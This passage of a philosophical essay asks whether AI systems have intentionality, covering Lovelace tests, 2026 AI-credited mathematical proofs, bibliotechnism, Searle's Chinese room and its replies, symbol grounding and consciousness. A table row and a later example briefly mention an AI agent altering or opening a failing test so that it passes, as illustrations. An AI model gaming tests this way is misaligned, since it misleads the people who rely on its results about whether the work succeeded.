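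Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 test, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and some constraints, and judges whether the system has met them. Riedl's example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. No story generator could pass in 2014, but today's chatbots can write such a story in seconds. This is evidence of the system's ability, but not of what it meant, if anything. People often cannot tell from a work whether a person made it. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 people with a background in cognitive or computer science to distinguish human art from images generated by DALL-E 2. In some conditions, they did no better than chance.

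### Three senses of "unintended"

Someone who says that nobody intended an AI system's output may mean that nobody foresaw it, that nobody specified it, or that nobody wanted it. Specifying an output here means supplying its content or the steps that lead to it.

People can specify a result without foreseeing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry describes how mathematicians used a computer in the 1970s to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. Parts of the proof are too complex for people to check directly. Nobody foresaw every detail, but people had written the procedure the computer used to work through the cases.

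| Result | Did anyone foresee it? | Did anyone specify it? | Did anyone want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator's product of two ten-digit numbers | No | Yes, through the steps of multiplication | Yes |
| The computer's part of the four-colour proof | Not in detail | Yes, through the procedure for checking cases | Yes |
| An agent altering a test so that it passes | Often, since evaluators check for it | No | No |
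| An AI system's solution to an open problem | No | Only what would count as a solution | Yes |
| A crack in a pavement | No | No | No |

Nobody intended the crack in any sense, and it is not about anything. The lack of a human intention is therefore not enough for intentionality, and a defender of the argument must rely on the kind of result. But people often wanted the most impressive results very much. Someone who hires a locksmith intends the door to open without knowing how the locksmith will open it. In the same sense, people who ask a machine to solve a famous problem intend it to find a solution. In such cases, the premise that no human intended the excess is true only in the sense that nobody foresaw or specified the details.

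### Two discoveries of 2026

An operator in linear algebra is a rule that moves every point of a space while preserving sums and multiples. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator T has a non-zero vector v for which

Tv = λv

where λ is a number. T therefore maps the line through v into itself, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, also has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The question is about complex spaces that a countable set of points can approximate.

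In December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample, an operator with no such subspace. The paper is five pages long, according to the Russian news report *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026). *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) says that the release credits an internal Claude model with the work. Anthropic researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the formal version of the proof, and three separate proof checkers accepted it. They also compared the formal statement with the original problem, which matters because a checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement is the one mathematicians meant.

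The other discovery is a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as towns to be connected by cable, given the cost of each possible link. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that makes no random choices and takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

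In both cases people chose the problem, trained the model on human mathematics and decided what would count as a solution, but they did not supply the solution. Lovelace's remark does not fit these results well. People knew how to order a machine to look for a counterexample, but not how to order it to carry out the steps that led to one. A defender of Lovelace could reply that developers specified those steps indirectly by writing the training program. This is true in the sense that the weights follow from the program, its data and its random numbers, but in that sense people can specify steps they know nothing about.

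Bringsjord's point about Go would count against these discoveries too. A simple program could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one, so finding a proof is also a task people know how to define. But the same program would eventually find every proof that human mathematicians have written, and nobody concludes from this that those proofs were unoriginal.

### Tracing the human share

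Credit for a discovery is not always so clear. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the best-known questions about them is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputed the credit. He said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work and said Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

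If Buckmaster is right, a person had thought of the method before the agents used it, and more of the result was specified than it seems. If OpenAI is right, the agents found the method independently. Deciding between these accounts would take records of who talked to whom, what instructions the agents received and what text the model had learned from, because the proof does not show where the method came from.

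Even complete records might not show how to divide credit between people and AI. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that infinite speeds can also arise without an outside force. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes a mathematician who solved a famous problem with Claude's help. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic credited the invariant subspace result to Claude, with help from people. The difference may reflect who had the ideas, but it may also reflect how people assign credit when they exchange ideas with AI. Either way, the claim that no human intended a result is not self-evident, because it needs evidence about how the result came about.

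Most of what models produce is also less original than these proofs. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

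These results are compatible with the discoveries in mathematics, where a model can make many attempts and a program can check each one. They make it harder to assume that the content of an ordinary reply came from the model. But they are not evidence against intentionality, because people also reuse ideas. A student who learns Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has thoughts about primes even though they add nothing to the proof.

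### Whether the lack of a human intention matters

Search can explain how a system reaches a result that nobody specified. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes systems in which one part proposes candidates and an evaluator guides the search towards better ones. People specify the test for success, and the search finds something that passes it. AlphaGeometry, for example, combines a language model with a program that makes logical deductions, and solves geometry problems at the level of the mathematical Olympiad. Such systems can reach results that are rare or absent in the human record.

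If five pages hold 10,000 characters from a set of 50, there are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible five-page papers, so no machine could find the invariant subspace counterexample by trying them in turn. The model must have had a far better way of choosing what to try. Perhaps it contained states about operators and subspaces, or perhaps it relied on patterns in mathematical text that happened to lead to the counterexample. Either way, the difficulty of the problem is the reason to look for such states, and the fact that the people who set it didn't know the answer gives no further reason.

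Suppose someone at Anthropic had found the same counterexample years earlier, kept it private and then given Claude the problem as a test. That person would have foreseen the exact result and wanted Claude to find it. Provided nothing about the earlier result had reached the model, its training, its activations and its five pages would be the same. It would be very odd if Claude's states were about operators only when nobody already knew the counterexample. Similarly, students can think about a problem even when their teacher knows the answer.

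Showing that no person already had the answer rules out copying, but not the other alternatives to intentionality. Ruling out copying is still useful, because an answer copied from a person would need no further explanation.

### Meaning without anyone's intention

An output could also be about something without the system having any intentionality of its own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. On this view, a model's words can have meaning, but only derivative meaning, which depends on words people have written. Even an accidental photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, because of what the author wrote on the original.

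Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. To show how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it clearly means something. It gets the meaning of its words from earlier uses and its structure from the original sentence.

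By contrast, a program that picks single words at random might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but Lederman and Mahowald hold that the string as a whole would mean nothing, because nothing in the process tied the words together. They think language models are more like the program that replaces names, because the models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. If they are right, a reply that no human foresaw, specified or wanted can still get all its meaning from people.

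Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts and describes it using those names, so the things the names refer to are also new.

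The invariant subspace counterexample is a similar case from real research, since its operator is also new. Bibliotechnism can explain this case fairly well. A mathematical paper can define a letter in words that already have meanings, and mathematical conventions settle what the letter refers to from then on. The name Marion Starlight is harder to explain because the text never defines it. The text only lists facts, some of which also fit other revolutionaries, and the name could refer to Robespierre even if one of those facts were wrong.

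Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where human intentions might give a new name its reference:

| Source of the intention | What it could contribute | Lederman and Mahowald's objection | What it leaves to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers in training | Standards for using words correctly | Models without this training could probably do the task too | The name and the choice of a person |
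| The model's creators | A general intention that its words have their usual meanings | One team might build a model to score sentences and another team the same model to chat, and it would be odd if only the second model's words referred | The name and the choice of a person |
| The user | An intention that the name refer to whoever the text describes | A program might produce the same prompt by chance, with no user | The name and a text that fits one person |
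| The reader | An interpretation of the finished text | Readers would understand the same marks if wind had made them in sand, where they mean nothing | Marks that a reader can interpret |

These objections vary in strength. The objection about the user depends on the judgment that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if the prompt had come about by chance, and someone could deny this. In the real case, a user did want the name to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald consider the appeal to readers the most promising answer for bibliotechnists, and they call their objection to it preliminary.

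They think a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. On Dennett's theory, and others like it, a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so new names would be evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald add that this should raise the confidence of anyone who thinks such a theory might be true. Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 0.3. If it is true, new names raise the chance that models have intentions from 0.5 to 0.9. If it is false, the chance stays at 0.1. The overall probability then rises from

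0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

to

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

These invented numbers illustrate how the evidence can make the conclusion more likely while leaving it probably false. Someone who gives the theory no credence, and thinks the evidence is irrelevant under the other theories, has no reason to change their mind.

### Reference through design intention

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* bases its answer on the creators' intentions. It argues against Steffen Koch, who holds that a model's names refer through chains of communication, as the philosopher Saul Kripke thought people's names do. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker. According to Koch, a model picks up names from its training text in the same way.

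The essay replies that a model treats its training text only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about people, much as someone might use philosophy books to count how often the word "and" occurs. This comparison seems too strong. The count of "and" would be the same whoever the books were about, but a model's predictions about what follows "Einstein" depend heavily on what people have written about him. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which, according to ChatGPT, repeat published information and do not come from introspection.

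The essay's positive proposal is more persuasive. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and use the same bank. When the bank's computer sends a message addressed to "SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, even though no employee has either man in mind. The customer's form and the general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers are enough to determine which one. A thermostat's display, "The temperature is 70.3 F", can likewise be true although the thermostat intends nothing, because people designed it to state truths. ChatGPT's designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, and the essay argues that the names it uses refer because that design succeeded.

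A general intention of this kind could cover a name that no designer has ever heard, but it does not explain why "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and not to another revolutionary. The bank has a record that links each message to one customer. If the model has anything similar, it must have selected Robespierre when it made up the name. It may instead have produced a description that fits several people and selected one only when the user guessed. Researchers could test this by stopping the conversation after the first reply, generating many continuations and checking whether they all reveal the same person.

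If they do, something in the model or in the text already written must make Robespierre the more likely choice. It could be a state that is about him in its own right, or it could work like the bank's record, which determines who a message is for without the computer having thoughts about anyone. The theories of representation that apply to a maze agent's states would also apply here. The name being new does not help to choose between them.

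The design account also counts against the argument from complexity. On the essay's view, an accidental duplicate of a language model would not print any true sentences, because no human intention would lie behind them. If that is right, human intentions give a model's sentences their meaning, and a sentence without even a general human intention behind it is less likely, rather than more likely, to be about anything.

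## The objection that computation is not understanding

John Searle's Chinese room argument is an objection to both the argument from goals and the argument from complexity. If a person could carry out every step of a program without understanding what it was for, then running the program would not be enough for understanding. This would be true whatever the program's goal and however surprising its results.

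### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers can infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that could do this too, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

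Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. The people outside call the symbols they send in "questions" and the ones he returns "answers", though he doesn't know this. From outside, his Chinese answers look as good as a native speaker's and as good as the answers he gives to questions in English, but he understands only the English ones.

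The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument two premises:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle concludes more generally that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Programs operate on symbols by their form, whereas beliefs and desires have content, and he holds that no amount of operating on form is enough to produce content.

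The argument concerns programs more than machines. Searle thinks that brains are machines that think, and that they run any number of programs. So even if the argument succeeds, a computer might understand something because of a feature other than its program. To rule this out, Searle adds that when he runs the program in the room, he has everything that a computer running it has.

The thought experiment also requires something no person could do. A language model with 20 billion weights may need about 40 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person who did one every second without rest would take nearly 1,300 years to produce one token. This doesn't show that the person would understand Chinese, but it is a reason to be cautious about intuitions about what such a process could produce.

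### A room that pursues a goal

In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper. That person did not need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols were chess moves, yet observers would see a player trying to win.

A similar example works for robots. Suppose a person in a closed room receives cards with numbers on them, looks the numbers up in a rulebook and sends other numbers back, stopping when a card reads 47. The incoming numbers come from a camera on a robot, the outgoing ones control its wheels, and 47 means it has reached its charging point. If someone puts a chair in the way, the incoming numbers change, the rules give different replies, and the robot goes round the chair. The robot reaches the charger every time, but the person never learns that the numbers have anything to do with a robot or a charger.

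This gives an argument against the second premise of the argument from goals:

1. If running a goal-directed program were enough for having states about its goal, the person would have states about the charger.
2. The person has no states about the charger.
3. So running a goal-directed program is not enough for having states about its goal.

The first premise of the argument from goals holds, because the person and the robot together form a goal-directed process in the weaker sense. The person also has goals, such as following the rules correctly, and is waiting for the number 47, which happens to mark the charger. A maze agent may be similar if its internal state is about the letter E on the map rather than the exit.

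The room can also produce surprising results. With enough time, someone could carry out the steps of an AI system's proof search by hand and solve a famous problem without knowing that it was about mathematics.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the person in the Chinese room is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. The system also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

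Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He adds that the only reason to believe the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what's in dispute.

David Cole and Ned Block reply that memorising the rules would not make Searle identical with the system, and that the result would be more like two people in one head. If someone asked in Chinese how tall he was or what he had for breakfast, the answers would not be Searle's and would not draw on his memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a related position the virtual mind reply. On this view, a running program might create a mind distinct from both the operator and the hardware, just as one games console can run a clever character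 who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English.

These replies expose a gap in the argument, because the operator's failure to understand Chinese does not entail that nothing in the room understands it. Cole makes the point by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons might find it absurd that together they produce someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. The replies do not show that the room understands Chinese, however. Its answers are the main evidence that it does, and Searle has given a reason not to treat answers as decisive. The physicist Roger Penrose still finds it implausible that such understanding could exist without affecting the operator's consciousness, while the philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle has never adequately answered the virtual mind reply.

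Searle's answer is weaker in the robot case. The person can memorise the rulebook, but the camera and wheels remain outside the person's head, so Searle cannot say that the whole system is inside the person. Someone could still hold that the person and robot together have a state about the charger. Searle has to argue instead that cameras and wheels contribute nothing to meaning.

### The robot reply

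Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means. People know because they have seen, cooked or eaten hamburgers, or have heard about them and can relate them to things they have seen. A computer that controlled a robot with cameras and arms might learn the same way.

Searle points out that people who make this reply already concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough, because they add causal relations with the world. He then imagines working inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and he doesn't know that the symbols he sends back move anything. He doesn't see what the robot's camera records, and he "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm".

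This answer is convincing only if a person who handles symbols would notice when the symbols acquired a meaning. Someone who holds a causal or informational theory of representation will deny this, because they think a state's content depends partly on things outside the system. The philosopher Margaret Boden also points out that we say people understand English, but not that their brains do, so Searle may be wrong to look for the robot's understanding inside its "brain". The thought experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because each side's verdict on it depends on a theory of meaning.

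Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would give up this belief if we learned that a formal program produced the robot's behaviour. Even if he is wrong about that, he is right that discoveries about the robot's insides could affect the belief. So the robot's intentionality would not be self-evident in the strict sense, however hard it was to doubt.

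### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols. A person who already speaks another language might decipher some of them, but someone with no language at all would never learn what any of them meant. The problem is to explain how symbols could mean anything to a system that has only other symbols.

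Harnad suggested that a system should first learn to sort things by the signals they produce in its sensors. It might learn to pick out horses and stripes, for example. The words for these categories would then be connected to the world, and the system could learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes. It could then recognise a zebra without having seen one before. Most words can therefore get their meaning indirectly, as long as some get it through the senses.

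Some models now receive images as well as text. Keshet argues that this has not solved the problem and that their intentionality is still derived. He cites studies in which models rely mainly on text and describe things that are not in the picture. These studies support the weaker conclusion that the models make limited use of images. People also make mistakes because they see what they expect to see, but this does not show that their vision is never about anything. If a model usually recognises zebras, and its answers change when the picture changes, it has some of the ability Harnad asked for.

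Tools and robot bodies add further connections, but they would make little difference to Searle's operator:

| What developers add | What connects the system with the world | What a person doing the computation by hand would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Light from an object affects the input | More numbers |
| Tools | The system's commands change something, and the result comes back | Numbers that depend partly on earlier replies |
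| A robot body | The system's movements change what its sensors record | Numbers that depend partly on earlier replies |

Tools are especially important when an agent works on software, because the program's failures cause the error messages the agent receives, and the agent's edits change the program. Since a program is made of symbols, the agent's contact with it is about as direct as contact can be, and much more direct than its contact with hamburgers. A robot can also discover some of its mistakes, such as when it reaches for a cup that is not there. Anyone with a causal or informational theory should count all this as progress, but Searle would say that the operator still has only symbols.

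In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Kang-Sin Choi responds to Harnad that grounding leaves no trace in a text. Someone who saw a dog and someone who did not can write the same sentence about it, so Choi concludes that whatever counts as meaning in communication must be readable from the sentence alone. This may explain why readers can learn from a model that has never seen a dog. But an ant could trace the same sentence in the sand by accident, so the sentence does not show that whatever produced it had internal states about dogs.

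### Sampling and choice

Keshet gives another reason for denying that language models are agents. A sampling program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness makes an output unpredictable but does not make anyone its author.

He contrasts this with a promise. A person who makes a promise takes on a commitment and can later recognise that they have broken it. A model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, and Keshet says that it treats neither statement as binding. Similarly, he says that models that generate several solutions select one by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising one reason as better than another.

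Keshet is right that drawing a token at random is not a choice, but a choice could occur before the draw. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.98 to a command that opens a failing test. The sampling program then has little influence on what happens. If the model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that made this command so probable. Keshet argues that no choice occurs there because models only match statistical patterns and lack original intentionality. He supports the second claim largely with Searle's and Harnad's arguments, so his account of sampling adds little independent evidence for it.

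He also writes that developers sample from a model only after training. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model's own attempts affect what it does later. A model trained this way does not learn only from text other people have written, though this does not make its attempts commitments.

Keshet's main conclusion is that language models are not morally responsible for what they do. This could be true even if they had intentionality. We don't hold dogs morally responsible, but when a dog waits at the door with its lead in its mouth, it has an expectation about a walk.

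### Words without intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and beliefs, and that language models cannot have these.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that her statement is false, because she meant the animal, even though her listeners naturally took her to mean the other kind of bat. They extend the point to every word, and argue that any sound or mark could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes are needed to connect it with the conventions of one of them.

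The attitudes do not have to be explicit. On their account, Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and her intention is the role one of these concepts plays in causing her to speak. They give three reasons for denying that language models have anything similar. A model gives the word "bat" the same code whichever kind the text is about. Its training teaches it to predict tokens. And the same sort of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so they see no way for a language model to register that its numbers stand for words.

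Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's text by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call this meaning "ersatz meaning". Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that bats can. The reader takes "bats" to mean the animals because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false, and may learn something true from it. They say a photocopy is different because it preserves what the original author meant.

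Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claims about how models work are the weakest part of their argument. "Bat" enters the network with the same code each time, but every layer then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so by the later layers the activations for "bat" in a sentence about caves differ from those in a sentence about cricket. If a state specific to the animal leads the model to write the word, that state comes close to their own description of an implicit intention. They could still ask what makes the state about animals and not just about words that occur near "cave". But researchers can investigate whether models have such states, so the argument's second premise is not self-evident.

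Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. They say that a model trained on the community's text would learn the same weights as one trained on English if the two bodies of text had the same statistics. That condition is very hard to meet. If the speakers had only swapped the meanings of "hot" and "cold", they would write that ice is hot, and the model would learn different patterns. To produce the same text with different meanings, the community would usually need to live in a world that differed in matching ways. An externalist could then say that the two models' states are about different things because their histories connect them with different worlds.

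### Baker's argument in the opposite direction

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker agreed with defenders of the argument from goals that agency requires intentionality, but concluded that machines cannot act. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reconstructs the argument from her 1981 paper roughly as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, something must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
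3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

According to Berkich, Baker treats the first premise as virtually self-evident. She bases the second on the view that forming an intention involves having and endorsing a thought such as "I shall do this", in which no name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus, for example, could demand that people find the killer of Laius without realising that he was demanding his own capture. For the third premise, Baker argues that no amount of information about something from the outside compels the thought "that is me", and that machines can only apply rules to such information.

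Baker and the defender of the argument from goals can therefore agree that nothing acts without intentionality. The defender starts from the claim that machines act, while Baker starts from the claim that they lack what action requires. Even if it is evident that action requires intentionality, this doesn't establish which of them is right. Baker's argument is also about intentions, and something that couldn't form intentions might still have beliefs.

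Berkich rejects the requirement of a first-person perspective. He uses Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention when a favourable attitude towards a result and a belief about how to achieve it cause the action in the right way. The belief can be about the agent even if the agent doesn't think of itself as "I". A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger might lose the seconds he needed to survive. Baker later distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective from the robust kind that only persons have. A dog that digs up a bone has the rudimentary kind, because it reasons from its own point of view without having a concept of itself.

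Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. It would fit a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disc. But machines can gather information that no programmer gave them and learn by trial and error. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the obstacles and worked out their own routes.

This reply shows that Baker has not proved machine action impossible. It doesn't show that the rovers act with intentions, because Davidson's account requires beliefs and favourable attitudes, and whether a rover has any is part of the original question. Berkich says the rovers come closer to Davidson's model, though only in the crudest way, and acknowledges that it takes further argument to show that a computer could have such attitudes at all.

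### Whether a low-level description rules out understanding

Critics often begin with a true description of an AI system, such as that it predicts tokens or multiplies numbers, and conclude that it understands nothing. The same reasoning would show that people understand nothing. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and seeing parts push one another, but nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise see chemicals passing between cells. If people have thoughts anyway, a low-level description that doesn't mention thoughts doesn't show that there are none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about proteins faces the same difficulty, since nothing in the signals a nerve cell receives shows whether they began in an eye or an ear.

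Searle's argument does not depend on this mistake. He thinks of a program as an abstract pattern that many different physical things could follow. In another version of his example, a person opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity, but Searle says that they lack the brain's power to cause intentional states, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

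Yet a computer is also a physical object with causal powers. Searle says it is an empirical question whether materials unlike those in brains could produce intentionality, like whether photosynthesis could occur without chlorophyll. He is certain that a program alone is not enough, but he offers no test for whether a machine has the right causal powers. So by his own standard, it is not self-evident that today's AI systems lack intentionality.

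The comparison with a rainstorm is not decisive either. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a computer's search for a proof can end in a real proof. Searle thinks understanding is more like digestion or rain, while his opponents think it is more like calculation, and neither comparison proves anything by itself. A low-level description of a system does not rule out understanding, but the fact that the system can also be described at a higher level is not evidence of understanding, since the same is true of a stomach.

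### Knowing as answering without limit

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* gives a different reply, based on the rulebook. A Chinese speaker can answer questions about the product of any two numbers, so a rulebook that matches the speaker must be able to do this too. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book cannot list all the answers and must contain a method for working them out. Choi concludes that the rulebook itself knows arithmetic, whether or not the person using it does.

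Choi calls a system's score its intelligence density:

I = log₂ N / C

N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, meaning roughly that none helps to predict another, and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so it scores log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. The method for long multiplication needs that table and about 100 bits of further rules. It covers 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so its score is about

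I ≈ 6.6n / 800.

The method's score is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8.3 for thousand-digit numbers. It grows without limit, while a table's score falls as the table gets longer. Choi says a system knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit. He thinks large language models meet this condition.

The distinction between storing answers and having a method is a good one. But Choi also identifies intentionality with having a method, which implies that a short multiplication program has intentionality. Searle would treat this implication as a refutation, as he did the implication that thermostats have beliefs.

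The definition also leaves out correctness, so a method that gave endless wrong answers could score just as well. Choi adds correctness separately, relative to a specified subject. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but right in a system whose only numbers are 0 and 1. He says that only the method and the subject together make up meaning. Searle could accept this and reply that people specify the subject, which would make the machine's intentionality derived. Choi calls his account of intentionality a competing frame, not a refutation of Searle's position on its own terms.

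### Consciousness and meaning

Searle later argued, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, that a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France counts, because the person could think it consciously. One of his reasons is that people always think of things in some particular way. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want water without wanting H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Searle holds that behaviour and causes alone cannot capture this difference, which exists from the person's point of view.

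On this view, consciousness could settle what a state is about when behaviour and training history leave several possibilities, such as the exit and the letter E. The view also makes the intentionality of AI systems depend on whether they are conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. Pursuing a goal or producing a complex result would matter only as evidence of consciousness. But anyone who uses the view to deny that AI systems have intentionality must also assume that they are not conscious, which is not self-evident either.

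The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the 1980 argument does not directly support the link with consciousness, and recent work is divided on that link. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) rejects the assumption that understanding requires conscious experience, whereas *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* (Masi, 2026) suggests that even a body may not be enough without such experience. *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse) distinguishes two kinds of consciousness, the basic awareness involved in any experience and a reflective kind in which a subject takes a stand on how things are and revises it in the light of reasons. Keshet and the early Baker deny that machines have something like the reflective kind, but a theory that ties aboutness to experience may require only the basic kind.

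In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness would not be enough either. He imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and has a goal, but finds no meaning in the signs. Krzanowski concludes that a conscious, goal-directed system could still lack meaning of its own. To have it, he argues, the system would also need a commitment to the truth, with states that could be correct or incorrect for the system itself. He thinks current language models have no mechanism for this.

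The example shows that someone can write signs without understanding them, but it doesn't show that a conscious being with a goal could have no states about anything. The copier can see that one sign is shaped like a bird, believe that the last line is crooked and want to straighten it. These states are about the signs as shapes, and the belief could be false. The person who unknowingly steers the robot likewise has thoughts about cards and numbers, though not about the charger. An AI system with states like the copier's would still have intentionality, even if it didn't understand what it wrote.
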